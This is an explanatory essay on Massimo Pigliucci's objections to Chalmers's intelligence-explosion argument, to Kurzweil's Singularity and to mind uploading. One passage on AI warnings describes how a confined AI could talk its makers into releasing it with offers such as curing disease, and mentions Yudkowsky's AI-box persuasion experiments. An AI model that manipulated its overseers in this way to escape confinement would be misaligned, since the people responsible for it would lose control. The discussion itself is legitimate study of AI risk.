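# Massimo Pigliucci's skepticism about the Singularity and mind uploading

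## Who is Massimo Pigliucci, and which ideas was he answering?

Massimo Pigliucci (born 1964) is a philosopher of science at the City College of New York. He began his career as an evolutionary biologist, and many readers now know him for his books on Stoicism. Between 2009 and 2014 he wrote a series of pieces criticizing two linked ideas about the future. The first is the technological Singularity, a predicted period of technological change so fast that it transforms human life, usually because machines come to exceed human intelligence. The second is mind uploading, which means moving or copying a person's mind from the brain to a computer.

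### His career and his writings on AI

Pigliucci grew up in Rome and took a doctorate in genetics at the University of Ferrara. His City College of New York faculty profile, *Massimo Pigliucci*, lists two more doctorates, in evolutionary biology from the University of Connecticut and in philosophy from the University of Tennessee. As a biologist, he studied how genes and environment interact to shape an organism. He also spent years debating creationists in public. When the American Association for the Advancement of Science elected him a fellow, it cited both his research and his "public defense of evolutionary biology from pseudo-scientific attack".

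After Pigliucci moved into philosophy, he specialized in the demarcation problem, which is how to tell science from pseudoscience. His book *Nonsense on Stilts* (2010) is about that problem, and he already had it in mind when he turned to the futurists.

Most of his writing about AI appeared in informal places. *Rationally Speaking* started as an internet column in 2000, became a blog in 2005 and closed in March 2014. He co-hosted a podcast of the same name with the writer Julia Galef from 2010 to 2015, and after the blog closed he edited a web magazine, *Scientia Salon*. He told his readers that a blog was no place for scholarly discussion, and he filled his posts with jokes, some of them at the expense of the people he criticised. His most formal text on the subject is a chapter in *Intelligence Unbound* (Blackford and Broderick, 2014), a collection by philosophers, scientists, novelists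 and advocates of uploading.

The main texts, in order:

- November 2009: The day after hearing the philosopher David Chalmers speak in New York, Pigliucci posted an attack on Chalmers's argument that superintelligent machines are coming.
- 2010: He debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who warns about the dangers of superintelligent AI, on the video site Bloggingheads.tv. A written version followed in MIRI's *New Transcript* (2013). MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky helped to found.
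- April 2011: Pigliucci (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, went through an essay by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil and concluded that Kurzweil was a crank.
- December 2012: Pigliucci (2012) reported the results of a reader poll about what happens to Captain Kirk in the *Star Trek* transporter, a puzzle about personal identity.
- July 2013: Pigliucci, in *Philosophy not in the business of producing theories*, criticised the idea that the mind is a computer. He mentioned there that the editors of a new collection on the Singularity had invited him to be its "token skeptic".
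- August 2013: Pigliucci (2013) argued that the Church–Turing thesis, a famous claim about what step-by-step methods can calculate, does not show that minds are computers.
- October 2013: In Rationally Speaking's *The computational theory of mind* (2013), he and Galef took up the same subject with the philosopher Gerard O'Brien.
- 2014: Pigliucci (2014), in *Mind uploading*, answered Chalmers in twelve pages, directly after Chalmers's own chapter in *Intelligence Unbound*.
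- May 2020: Socrates (2020), in *Prof. Massimo Pigliucci*, interviewed him for 80 minutes on topics that included uploading, the Singularity and Kurzweil. ("Socrates" is the podcaster Nikola Danaylov.)

Chalmers developed his 2009 talks into a long paper, published in 2010, and his 2014 chapter is an excerpt from that paper. Pigliucci was therefore answering versions of the same work five years apart, first the part about superintelligence and then the part about uploading.

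### Accelerating change and the intelligence explosion

Writers use "Singularity" to mean several things. An entry on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, follows Yudkowsky in sorting them into three schools: "accelerating change", associated with Kurzweil; "intelligence explosion", associated with the statistician I. J. Good; and "event horizon", associated with the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, whose theme is unpredictability. The review of *Intelligence Unbound* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews defines the Singularity in terms close to Vinge's, as the moment when technology starts to change faster than people can predict or prepare for.

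Kurzweil's version of the Singularity is a claim about history. He argues that evolution and technology advance exponentially, with technology carrying on where biology left off, and he calls this the law of accelerating returns. A quantity that grows exponentially doubles in every fixed period, so ten doublings multiply it by about a thousand and twenty by about a million. Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs, beginning with physics and chemistry. In the fifth, human and machine intelligence merge, and in the sixth, intelligence spreads through the cosmos until, in his phrase, "the universe wakes up". He puts the Singularity at around 2045.

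Good's 1965 version starts with a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine would design better machines than people can. Its successor would be an even better designer, and so on, until human intelligence was far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

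Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's reasoning into a formal argument. He used "AI" for machine intelligence at least equal to an average human's, and "AI+" for a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
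3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers allowed generous timescales, using "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He also attached the words "absent defeaters" to every line of his argument. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a collective decision to ban the research could do this.

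Chalmers distinguished this argument from a "speed explosion", in which the machines get faster without necessarily getting cleverer. Suppose computer speed doubles with every two years of design work, and machines as capable as humans take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and then three months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, by which time speed would in theory be infinite. Chalmers pointed out that physical limits would stop this well before then, but he thought those limits might lie far above human level.

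In theory, accelerating change and an intelligence explosion can each happen without the other. Human engineers could keep inventing things at an ever faster pace without any machine designing its own successor, which would fit Kurzweil's law but would not be an explosion in Good's sense. An explosion could also begin after a long stretch of slow progress. Readers raised the distinction in the comments under the 2011 post, and Pigliucci replied that he could not see how an intelligence explosion could happen without accelerating change.

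### Three ways of uploading a mind

Most proposals for uploading rely on whole brain emulation, a computer model of a brain detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. Chalmers also used emulation in his argument for the Singularity, as one reason to expect AI. He argued that if the brain is a kind of machine, and people learn to copy it closely enough, the copy will do what a human brain does.

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, described three procedures, none of which anyone could carry out on a human being at the time.

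In destructive uploading, technicians freeze a brain and analyse it layer by layer, recording where the neurons are and how they connect. They load the results into a computer model that simulates how neurons behave. The process destroys the brain and, if all goes well, produces a working emulation of it.

Gradual uploading replaces the brain part by part while the person stays alive. In the most discussed version, a tiny robot attaches itself to one neuron and learns to imitate it. Once the imitation is good enough, the robot takes the neuron's place, perhaps passing the work to an outside computer by radio. This repeats until no biological neurons are left.

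Nondestructive uploading copies the brain and leaves it intact. It would need something like a hospital brain scanner, but with enough resolution to record the activity of individual neurons and of the synapses, the junctions between them. Chalmers wrote that no such scanner was expected soon. Unlike the other two procedures, this one would leave both the original person and a running copy.

Blackford and Broderick illustrate how far off all this was in 2013 with a Japanese supercomputer that had needed 40 minutes to simulate one percent of one second's worth of human brain activity. A machine would have to be about a quarter of a million times faster to keep pace with a whole brain. The book's introduction put such a machine perhaps 30 years away, assuming computers kept improving at their usual rate.

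### The mind as a computation

A computer model of a tornado can't knock down a house, so why would anyone expect a model of a brain to have a mind? The usual answer draws on two ideas from the philosophy of mind.

One idea Pigliucci was answering is the computational theory of mind, the view that mental processes are computations. *Computational theory of mind*, a Cambridge University Press book, states it as "the mind is a computing system". A child adding 58 and 67 on paper is doing a computation. Eight and seven make fifteen, so the child writes 5 and carries 1. Five, six and the carried 1 make twelve, so the answer is 125. The child can get this right by following the rules for the digits, without thinking about what the numbers count. Philosophers call rules of this kind syntax and the meaning of the symbols semantics. On the classical version of the theory, which Pigliucci traced to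 Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor in the 1960s and 1970s, human reasoning is also the manipulation of symbols by rules. He took his definition of the theory from a version on which the mind "literally is a digital computer".

The standard model of such a computer is the Turing machine, an idealised device that reads and writes symbols one at a time according to a fixed table of rules. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that some of these machines are universal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* explains that a universal machine can mimic any other Turing machine when given that machine's table of rules as input. An ordinary laptop does roughly this when it switches from a chess program to a spreadsheet. If thinking is computation of this kind, the same general-purpose hardware could run a mind, given the right program.

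The other idea is functionalism, which defines a mental state by its causes and effects, whatever its physical makeup. Similarly, a clock that runs on a spring and one that runs on a quartz crystal are both clocks because they keep time. A functionalist might say that pain is whatever state is normally caused by injury and normally makes a person cry out and pull away.

A substrate is the physical material in which a mind or a computation is realised. The same song can be stored on a vinyl record or a phone, which are two different substrates. Supporters of uploading think that a mind, like the song, can exist in more than one substrate.

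Functionalism and the computational theory are often held together, but they are separate claims. Functionalism does not specify what sort of process can do a mind's work, while the computational theory specifies computation. A person could be a functionalist and still doubt that a digital computer can play every role that brain cells play. Chalmers's case for uploading relies on a functional isomorph, a system made of other material whose parts play the same causal roles as the parts of a brain. He acknowledged that whether a computer could be one depends on whether it can calculate everything that neurons do.

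Chalmers also answered the storm example. He argued that a simulation reproduces properties that depend only on how the parts are organised, but not those that depend on the material. A simulated computer is therefore really a computer, although a simulated rainstorm is not wet. Chalmers thought consciousness, like being a computer, depends only on organisation. Biological theorists, the best known being the philosopher John Searle, treat it more like digestion, as something that living tissue does. In *Intelligence Unbound*, the editors paired Chalmers with Pigliucci to represent these two positions.

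### Intelligence, consciousness and personal identity

Suppose someone has gone through destructive uploading, and the emulation is now running and answering e-mail. We can ask at least three questions about it.

Whether a machine is intelligent is a question about what it can do. In his argument about superintelligence, Chalmers measured intelligence by behaviour alone so that the argument would not depend on anything happening inside the machine. A system that produced superintelligent work would transform the world even if it felt nothing.

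A being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being, for example if it sees colours or feels pain. Ability seems to be separate from feeling. Chess programs beat grandmasters, but few people think they enjoy winning, and most people believe that a mouse can suffer even though it will never learn chess. Chalmers observed that nobody has a "consciousness meter", so even a complete physical description of a system seems to leave open whether it is conscious.

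Even if the emulation is conscious, is it the person who went into the laboratory? This is the problem of personal identity. Chalmers imagined a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and therefore has exactly the same kind of experiences. The twin is still somebody else, because if a murderer kills Chalmers and spares the twin, Chalmers is dead. Philosophers discussed cases like this long before uploading came up. *Thought experiment 12* (Edmonds, 2025) retells the best known of them, Derek Parfit's teletransporter, a machine that scans a traveller's brain and body and transmits the information at the speed of light.

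According to Olson, a philosopher who writes on personal identity, people who hope to survive by uploading usually assume that a person continues to exist through psychological continuity. On this view, you are the same person you were yesterday because your memories and character today resemble yesterday's and were caused by them. If an upload's mental life were related to yours in the same way, the upload would be you. On a biological view of identity, a person survives only if the brain or the living organism does.

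Someone can give different answers to the three questions without contradiction. A person might expect machines to outthink every human being and still refuse to be uploaded, because she believes the upload would feel nothing or would be a stranger with her memories. Chalmers was confident about the first two questions and much less so about the third. He thought an upload would very probably be conscious, but wrote that he would hesitate before undergoing destructive uploading because he was not sure he would survive it.

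## Why did he reject forecasts of a Singularity and warnings about AI?

Pigliucci thought people forecasting a Singularity had not justified their confidence. He first said so in November 2009, after hearing Chalmers speak at the Graduate Center of the City University of New York. Most of his complaints were about how Chalmers argued. Chalmers published the full argument the following year, so we can check each complaint against a more careful version than the one Pigliucci heard.

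### Chalmers's case for superintelligence

In his 2010 paper, Chalmers argued that human-level machines (AI) would lead to machines smarter than any person (AI+), and then to superintelligence (AI++), unless something prevented it. He gave separate reasons for each step.

David Chalmers had two main arguments that there will be AI. The first is that people will learn to emulate the brain. The second is that evolution, a blind process, produced human intelligence, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it too, and much faster.

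The step from AI to AI+ relies on what Chalmers called extendible methods, which people can easily improve to produce a more intelligent system. Human reproduction is not obviously one of them, since improving the process of conception does not produce cleverer children. Brain emulation may not be one either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is only as clever as the original. But programmers can improve almost any program, and researchers can improve a learning algorithm or run it for longer. If AI came from programming or machine learning, AI+ should follow soon after.

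Chalmers needed a "proportionality thesis" to get from AI+ to AI++. It holds that a more intelligent system is also better, by at least the same proportion, at designing intelligent systems. If every generation of machines is 10 percent more intelligent than the one before, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gain starts at 10 percent and halves with each generation, the total gain never reaches 22 percent. Chalmers raised this problem himself, and he took it more seriously than the idea that humans are already close to an upper limit. He was still fairly optimistic, because small differences in ability between people seem to make a large difference to what they design. His example was Alan Turing, who came up with the computer, while an average person comes up with nothing of the sort.

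### What survives of the 2009 objections

Pigliucci took a different argument from the talk. He understood Chalmers to be extending the rapid growth of computing power to predict an explosion of intelligence. He objected that extending a trend is a bad way to make predictions unless you understand what causes it, and nobody understood what causes intelligence. One of his readers compared it to predicting that competitive cyclists will one day break the sound barrier because they have been getting faster for a century.

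Whether Chalmers argued this way was disputed. When Pigliucci asked him after the talk, Chalmers denied having used the word "extrapolation", but colleagues told Pigliucci that he had used it several times. Richard Brown, a philosopher who had also been in the audience, replied to Pigliucci on the Brains blog in *The Singularity, Again*. He could not remember whether Chalmers had said the word, but insisted that the argument did not depend on it. As Brown understood it, the argument relied on evolution and extendible methods.

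Chalmers's 2010 paper supports Brown. Chalmers wrote that the biggest bottleneck was software, that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and that hardware trends were therefore a poor guide. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, and put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat more than half. The objection may have been fair to the talk, but it doesn't apply to the paper. It applies better to some other forecasts, such as Yudkowsky's 1996 article, which used hardware trends to predict a Singularity by 2021. Yudkowsky later marked the article obsolete.

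Chalmers still extrapolated somewhat in the paper. He expected AI+ to follow AI partly because people have nearly always been able to improve their computer programs. But that trend has to continue for only one more step, so relying on it assumes less than extending a curve decades into the future.

Pigliucci also accused Chalmers of confusing computing power with intelligence. He wrote that machines already calculated far faster than people but were nowhere near intelligent. A reader objected that computers were well behind brains in computing power, because a good processor of the day had about 730 million transistors and a brain has around a hundred billion neurons. Pigliucci replied that neurons do not work like transistors. But he and Chalmers agreed on the main point, since Chalmers stipulated that making a system faster does not by itself make it more intelligent.

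Pigliucci wrote that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ and AI++. A reader posted a link to a recording of Chalmers and said that he does define them, and he certainly does in the paper. But the definitions assume that intelligence is a quantity, so that one can compare the gap between a person and a machine with the gap between a mouse and a person. When people at the talk questioned this, Chalmers answered that he only needed some quantity "G", an answer that Pigliucci thought explained nothing.

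In the paper, Chalmers defined G as any ability that meets two conditions: people can build a system that has more of it than they do, and having more of it brings at least proportionately more ability to build systems that have it. He then added a second ability, H, that people care about and that rises when G rises far enough. For example, G might be programming skill and H some kind of reasoning. If these conditions hold, G grows with every generation of systems, and H eventually grows too. The argument doesn't require deciding what intelligence is or whether it is one thing.

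This deals with the complaint about definitions, but it leaves open whether any ability behaves like G. Brown reported that Ned Block, another philosopher, had suggested at a later seminar that human intelligence might be a "bag of tricks" that would not explode. Pigliucci had a similar worry. In 2011 he wrote that believers in the Singularity were assuming that intelligence is a single kind of thing, measurable on a simple scale. Chalmers accepted that abilities that go together in people might not go together in machines.

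In his later reply to critics, Chalmers parodied I. J. Good's argument about machines. A teacher in the audience at Berkeley had remarked that what applies to designing machines might also apply to teaching people. Chalmers turned the remark into an argument about a "superteacher", who is better than every existing teacher at every kind of teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and soon there would be a teaching explosion, which few people would expect. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so Good's can be better only if designing machines differs from teaching people. Chalmers could see possible differences, such as the limited capacity of a student's brain. He wrote that the prospects for a Singularity might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 responses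 to his paper had concentrated on it.

Pigliucci, who was not one of the respondents, had not focused on it either. He came closest in a 2011 comment, saying that machines might or might not be able to design better machines, and that the process would very likely run into limits. This is reasonable, but Chalmers's argument requires only enough steps to get far beyond human ability, so it depends on where the limits are.

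The charge that Chalmers shifted the burden of proof looks weaker. According to Pigliucci, Chalmers gave no reasons for his premises and left it to everyone else to prove him wrong. But Pigliucci's own post describes Chalmers talking about evolving intelligent machines in a simulated world, which is at least part of a reason, even if Pigliucci thought it muddled several meanings of "evolution". In the paper, Chalmers argued for every premise. He also put a burden on both sides, asking opponents to say which step fails and proponents to make the case that no obstacle will stop the process. The charge has some force where he says there is "little reason to think" that humans are near the upper limit of intelligence, because not knowing of a limit doesn't show that there isn't one. Still, he argued that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the top.

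Finally, Pigliucci mocked the defeaters. If a defeater is anything that could get in the way, then Chalmers was only saying that superintelligence will arrive unless it doesn't. Chalmers saw the same danger, which is why he counted only things that stop intelligent systems from using an ability they already have. He sorted defeaters into two classes:

- Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a global war or a shortage of energy.
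- Motivational defeaters are cases in which people or machines do not want to build a more intelligent successor, or in which someone prevents them from doing it.

If AI+ could not design anything better than itself, this would make one of the premises false rather than count as a defeater, so the argument does contain a claim that could be wrong. Chalmers admitted that the definition is imprecise, since a shortage of resources might stop a system from using its ability or might mean that it never had the ability.

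The defeaters limit what the argument can predict. Chalmers thought the motivational ones were the most likely. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the American government would not block the research, for fear that another country would get there first. At the seminar that Brown described, the philosopher Jesse Prinz said that human extinction was more likely than a Singularity. Prinz could be right and Chalmers's argument could still be sound, because its conclusion is conditional on there being no defeaters. Pigliucci was wrong to call the argument empty, but judging whether superintelligence is coming also requires knowing how likely the defeaters are.

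### The case against Kurzweil

In April 2011 Pigliucci turned to Kurzweil, whose arguments were much easier to criticize. He worked through a single essay, the opening chapter of Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. The chapter defines the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so quickly and deeply that it transforms human life irreversibly. Pigliucci replied that by this definition there had already been several Singularities. This is a fair criticism of the definition, but it does not apply to Good's version, which requires machines that design better machines.

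Pigliucci then looked at the evidence for the law of accelerating returns. Kurzweil had drawn charts that arrange major events as a countdown to the Singularity. One includes the Milky Way, the first flowering plants, rock art and the transistor. Kurzweil took his events from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar", which Sagan had meant to convey the age of the universe. Pigliucci called the selection arbitrary, and this is probably his best point against Kurzweil. People know and care more about recent events, so anyone who picks milestones by hand will tend to pick a lot of recent ones. The gaps between milestones will then shrink towards the present, whether or not change has sped up.

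He also objected to the way Kurzweil lumped biology and technology together as "evolution". As a biologist, he replied that biological evolution does not grow exponentially, and that technology is a different kind of process because inventions need designers and species do not. He doubted that anyone could measure technological change as a whole, since the speed of microprocessors, for example, is only one part of it. A reader who accepted the point about biology replied that several technologies did seem to be improving exponentially, including LEDs and camera megapixel counts. That may be true, but trends in a few products are weak evidence for a law about the history of the universe.

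Some of the post is about how religious Kurzweil sounds. Kurzweil wrote of his own "progressive awakening", of people taking control of their mortality, and of the destiny of the universe. Pigliucci compared the six epochs to the great chain of being, an old ranking of everything that exists from minerals up to God, with human-computer hybrids replacing the angels and the Singularity replacing God. The comparison is funny and might help explain why people find the Singularity attractive. But a forecast can sound religious and still be right, so the points about evidence matter more.

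Several commenters complained that Pigliucci had attacked the weakest version of the Singularity. One thought he had "nailed" Kurzweil but had argued only against "the silliest person in the room". This reader suspected that the intelligence explosion argument was also wrong but could not find the mistake, and wanted Pigliucci to look for it. Pigliucci answered that Kurzweil was by far the most visible person in the room, with a magazine cover and a documentary on the way, and that Chalmers cited him often. Another reader agreed, saying that the only faculty debate he could remember from three years at college was about Kurzweil's book.

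This is a good reason to criticise Kurzweil, but it doesn't refute Good's argument. Chalmers cited Kurzweil but suggested that Kurzweil's dates were too optimistic, and he said explicitly that he was using "singularity" to mean Good's intelligence explosion. When a commenter pressed the point, Pigliucci said that all the versions seemed "nuts" to him, for slightly different reasons, and asked what was so compelling about Yudkowsky's.

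### The "Pigliucci paradox"

Pigliucci ended the 2011 post with what he thought might be a knockdown argument, which he jokingly called the "Pigliucci paradox". It adapts the Fermi paradox. In 1950, when colleagues said the galaxy was probably full of intelligent life, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where it all was. Even a civilisation that spread slowly would have had time to cross the galaxy by now. Pigliucci applied the same reasoning to the Singularity. If Singularities are likely and end with intelligence filling the universe, we should already have noticed one from elsewhere, since there is no particular reason why Earth should have the first one.

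The argument has some force against Kurzweil, whose last epoch is this kind of cosmic takeover, but very little against Chalmers. If engineers on a distant planet built machines far more intelligent than themselves, and the machines never left it, we would have no way of knowing. The absence of visible signs of alien machines is therefore not much evidence about whether machines will outthink people on Earth.

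Even against Kurzweil, the argument works only if the effects of a Singularity elsewhere have had time to reach us. Machines that left a galaxy two billion light years away one billion years ago could not have arrived yet. Kurzweil had speculated about getting around the speed of light, and Pigliucci correctly pointed out that this would break a law of nature. But the same limit means that Pigliucci's paradox only rules out Singularities that were close enough or early enough to have reached us.

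Another reply, which one commenter suggested among other possibilities, is that intelligent life may be extremely rare. Pigliucci agreed that Fermi's question has reasonable answers when people are searching for aliens, but he did not think they worked here, because if a Singularity were that easy, it would have happened already. This doesn't follow, since building superintelligent machines might be easy for any species that has computers, but if such species almost never appear, there may be none nearby to cause a Singularity.

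But rarity is a problem for Chalmers as well. In his reply to critics, he discussed a point made by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, who write about the future of AI, that evolution may produce intelligence only by extraordinary luck. Anyone who wonders about this must live on a planet where intelligence evolved, so our existence is little evidence of how often that happens. In that case, we can't conclude that engineers could easily repeat what evolution did. Chalmers thought octopuses were some evidence against this view, because they seem to have evolved intelligence separately. Even so, he decided to rely mainly on brain emulation and give the argument from evolution a secondary role. Someone who uses the rarity of life to answer Pigliucci should probably do the same.

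### Warnings about AI, and the debate with Yudkowsky

Chalmers and Yudkowsky were worried about the goals superintelligent machines would have. Chalmers gave the example of a machine that values scientific progress and is neutral about whether humans exist. He thought we could not expect people to survive in the long run if such a machine existed.

In 2009 Pigliucci's answer to warnings about AI was to unplug the machines. Chalmers had proposed building the first AIs inside a simulated world and watching them before giving them access to ours, and Pigliucci could not see how a program would "leak" out. In the paper, Chalmers explained that an AI would probably get out by persuading someone. It could offer to cure diseases or end poverty if its makers connected it to the outside world. A superintelligence that understood human psychology could work out what to say, and it might learn enough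 psychology just from reading human texts. Yudkowsky had run experiments in which one person played the AI and tried to talk another into letting it out.

Pulling the plug has the same weakness, because someone has to want to do it. Chalmers also thought that if the simulated beings were conscious, switching them all off would be a kind of genocide, so he suggested slowing the simulation down instead. He still thought confinement could help with early systems not yet far beyond human level. Pigliucci's remark is a sensible first thought about machines like those, but it does not address the worry about superintelligence.

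He discussed these ideas with Yudkowsky in a 2010 video called "The Great Singularity Debate". MIRI describes it as an attempt to examine the assumptions behind the Singularity. According to viewers, the conversation soon turned to consciousness. Yudkowsky said that a system is intelligent by definition if it can solve problems across a wide enough range of subjects. Pigliucci thought such a system might only be simulating intelligence. He compared it to a computer model of photosynthesis, which doesn't produce sugar. Yudkowsky answered that thinking is more like arithmetic, where a simulated sum gives the same answer as a real one.

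Yudkowsky's reply works well for intelligence. If a machine finds a cure for a disease, the cure is real, however the machine found it. The reply works less well for consciousness, because the two men disagreed about whether consciousness resembles arithmetic or photosynthesis in the first place.

A commenter under the 2011 post told Pigliucci that he had won the debate on rhetoric but had "stubbornly" conflated intelligence and consciousness. Pigliucci gladly accepted the first point but denied that his argument was incoherent. Another reader thought Yudkowsky was the one who had missed the point. The first commenter then softened a little, called the debate a game of "burden-of-proof hot potato", and suggested that Pigliucci grant Yudkowsky's view of the mind for the sake of argument and criticise the Singularity on that basis.

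The commenter was right about the danger of AI. Pigliucci linked intelligence to consciousness because they occur together in every intelligent creature we know of. This is a reason to wonder whether a machine could have one without the other, but it does not show that it couldn't. The warning is about what machines would do, and a machine that felt nothing could still be better than people at planning and have goals that were bad for them.

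Pigliucci reportedly made one suggestion in the debate that does bear on the warning, which was that an AI might look at its own goals and decide to change them. This surprised one viewer, but Chalmers treated a similar possibility as a serious philosophical question. David Hume thought that a perfectly rational being could want anything at all, while Immanuel Kant thought that a fully rational being would also be moral. If Kant was right, superintelligent machines might be more moral than we are, but they would also be harder to control, because they might reject the values we gave them. Chalmers leaned towards Hume, but said he could not be certain.

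## Why did he doubt that an uploaded mind would be conscious, or would be you?

In a 2014 chapter, Pigliucci responded to Chalmers on whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. He gave four reasons to doubt that it would be conscious, and one to think that the original person would be dead. John Danaher, a legal scholar and philosopher, discussed the exchange in two posts for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He thought Pigliucci might be right about consciousness but had missed the point about identity.

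### Chalmers's case for a conscious upload

Chalmers admitted that nobody knows how a silicon system could be conscious. But nobody knows how a mass of neurons could be conscious either, so he didn't think our ignorance was a reason to favour neurons over silicon. He asked readers to imagine a functional isomorph of a brain. It has a computational element for every neuron, with the same inputs and outputs as that neuron, and it copies anything else in the brain that turns out to matter. Artificial eyes, ears and limbs connect it to the world.

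Suppose surgeons turn a living brain into this system one neuron at a time. Each new part does exactly what the old one did, so the patient behaves as she always has and keeps saying that she is conscious. Chalmers saw three things that could happen to her consciousness:

- It could vanish suddenly, when the surgeons replace one particular neuron. But they could replace that neuron in ten smaller steps, and divide those steps again, until a speck of matter made the difference between full consciousness and none. Chalmers thought this extremely unlikely.
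- It could fade. Halfway through, she might see only in black and white while believing that nothing had changed. She would be badly out of touch with her own experience, even though her brain was working as well as ever.
- It could stay. Chalmers thought this by far the most plausible, and if it is right, consciousness depends on how a system is organised and not on its material.

He added that people would come to accept this once they had friends and relatives with partly replaced brains who behaved normally. They probably would, but that wouldn't show they were right.

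Danaher leaned towards functionalism, but he had two worries about the argument. First, Chalmers's reply to the possibility that consciousness would fade might assume what he was trying to prove, because someone who thinks consciousness is biological already expects that a copy could work perfectly and still be wrong about its own experience. Second, Danaher thought Chalmers had made a "pretty colossal assumption" in supposing that we know what a perfect copy would have to include. Chalmers openly assumed that such copies are possible.

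### Is the mind a computer?

Pigliucci thought uploading depended on the computational theory of mind, so he tried to undermine that theory. He began with Jerry Fodor, one of its founders, who later thought his followers had taken it too far. Fodor distinguished modular mental processes from global ones. A modular process handles a narrow kind of input and ignores most of what you know, which is why two equal lines in a visual illusion can still look unequal after you have measured them. A global process can draw on anything you know, as when you decide whether to believe a witness. In IEET's second post, Danaher quotes Pigliucci as reporting that only modular processes are computational in any strong sense, and that consciousness is a global process.

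Danaher called this little more than an appeal to authority. Pigliucci gave none of Fodor's reasoning and did not cite the published reply by Steven Pinker, the psychologist Fodor was criticising. Fodor was also discussing a particular kind of computation, which applies rules to symbols. When Pigliucci used the same argument in July 2013, a reader objected that there are other computational theories, such as connectionism, which explains thinking by networks of simple units. Fodor could therefore be right about symbols but wrong about an upload that copied neurons, which would be a network.

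In the July post Pigliucci also endorsed John Searle's "Chinese room" argument. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book. People pass him questions in Chinese, he looks up which characters to pass back, and his answers are good enough that the room seems to understand the language. Pigliucci concluded that following rules for symbols never produces an understanding of what they mean. One reader replied that the same argument would apply to brains, because if the room were filled with single-celled organisms passing electrical impulses to each other, none of them would understand Chinese either. Pigliucci could answer that living cells have some power that rule books lack, but the thought experiment doesn't show what that power is.

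His next argument, the best of his points about computation, was about the Church–Turing thesis. Many philosophers thought Turing had proved that his universal machine can imitate any machine, including a brain. In August 2013 Pigliucci explained why this is a mistake, relying on the philosopher and Turing expert Jack Copeland, who called it a "myth". Turing's result is only about Turing machines, and whether one of them can model a brain is a separate question, which Copeland considered open. Pigliucci named Daniel Dennett and Paul and Patricia Churchland among those who had made this mistake.

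This removes a supposed proof that minds are computers, but it doesn't show that they aren't. A reader of the August post pointed out that physicists have found no law that a computer can't simulate to any desired precision. The reader also objected that "hypercomputers", theoretical machines that could calculate more than a Turing machine, rely on abilities like running for an infinite time. To turn Copeland's point into an objection to uploading, someone would have to find something neurons do that no computer can calculate, even approximately.

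Pigliucci also mentioned that there are problems no computer can solve, according to SelfAwarePatterns' *Massimo Pigliucci’s pessimistic view of mind uploading* (2014), a blogger's summary of the chapter. Turing showed, for example, that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. But a commenter replied that nobody has shown that human brains can solve these problems either.

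A reader who broadly favoured the computational theory raised another difficulty for it in a comment on the July post. The Sahara has something like 10²⁸ moving grains of sand. With a strange enough scheme for deciding which movements count as inputs and outputs, someone could match them, for an instant, to the steps of a conscious mind. The reader asked whether the desert would then have experiences. In August, Pigliucci discussed a similar example, a bucket of water whose microscopic motions could be said to run any program. He saw no good reason to accept that everything computes everything, and noted that if it did, the computational theory would explain nothing about minds in particular. Chalmers's version is less exposed to this problem, because the parts of an isomorph have to affect one another as neurons do, whatever the inputs. Sand grains can be matched to a mind only after they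 have moved, and a slightly different breeze would spoil the match.

### Simulated sugar and silicon neurons

Pigliucci's third argument, which he had also used against Yudkowsky, was that simulated photosynthesis makes no sugar. In the discussion under his 2011 post on Kurzweil, Pigliucci asked a reader whether he would be happy with a virtual heart that pumped virtual blood.

SelfAwarePatterns replied that a simulated brain connected to the right machinery could move real arms. That seems right about behaviour. A computer can't pump blood by calculating, as a heart does by beating, but a brain controls muscles by sending signals, and a computer can send signals too. We don't know whether experience is more like those signals or more like the sugar that photosynthesis produces. The photosynthesis example is therefore a good warning against assuming that every simulation is the real thing,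 and Danaher accepted it as one, but it doesn't settle which kind of thing consciousness is.

Pigliucci's fourth argument is about chemistry. All known life is based on carbon, and he thought silicon was the only other element that could form molecules of similar complexity. If so few materials can support life, perhaps few can support consciousness. Neurons have to "grow, produce synapses, release and respond to chemical signals", which they couldn't do if their chemistry changed too much. He wrote that only experiments can settle whether silicon neurons could work as well.

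He illustrated this in 2011 with chess, which you can play on a wooden board or a virtual one but not on just any surface, because the surface has to allow the right relations between the pieces. Functionalists can accept this, since they think only that more than one kind of thing could be a brain, not that anything could.

Danaher found the argument from chemistry somewhat persuasive, although he suspected that digital life might already exist, depending on what counts as life. Engineers who copied every detail of a brain would have made another biological brain, and if they left something out, it might be the part that mattered. People who build an artificial heart can check whether blood is flowing, but no similar check exists for consciousness.

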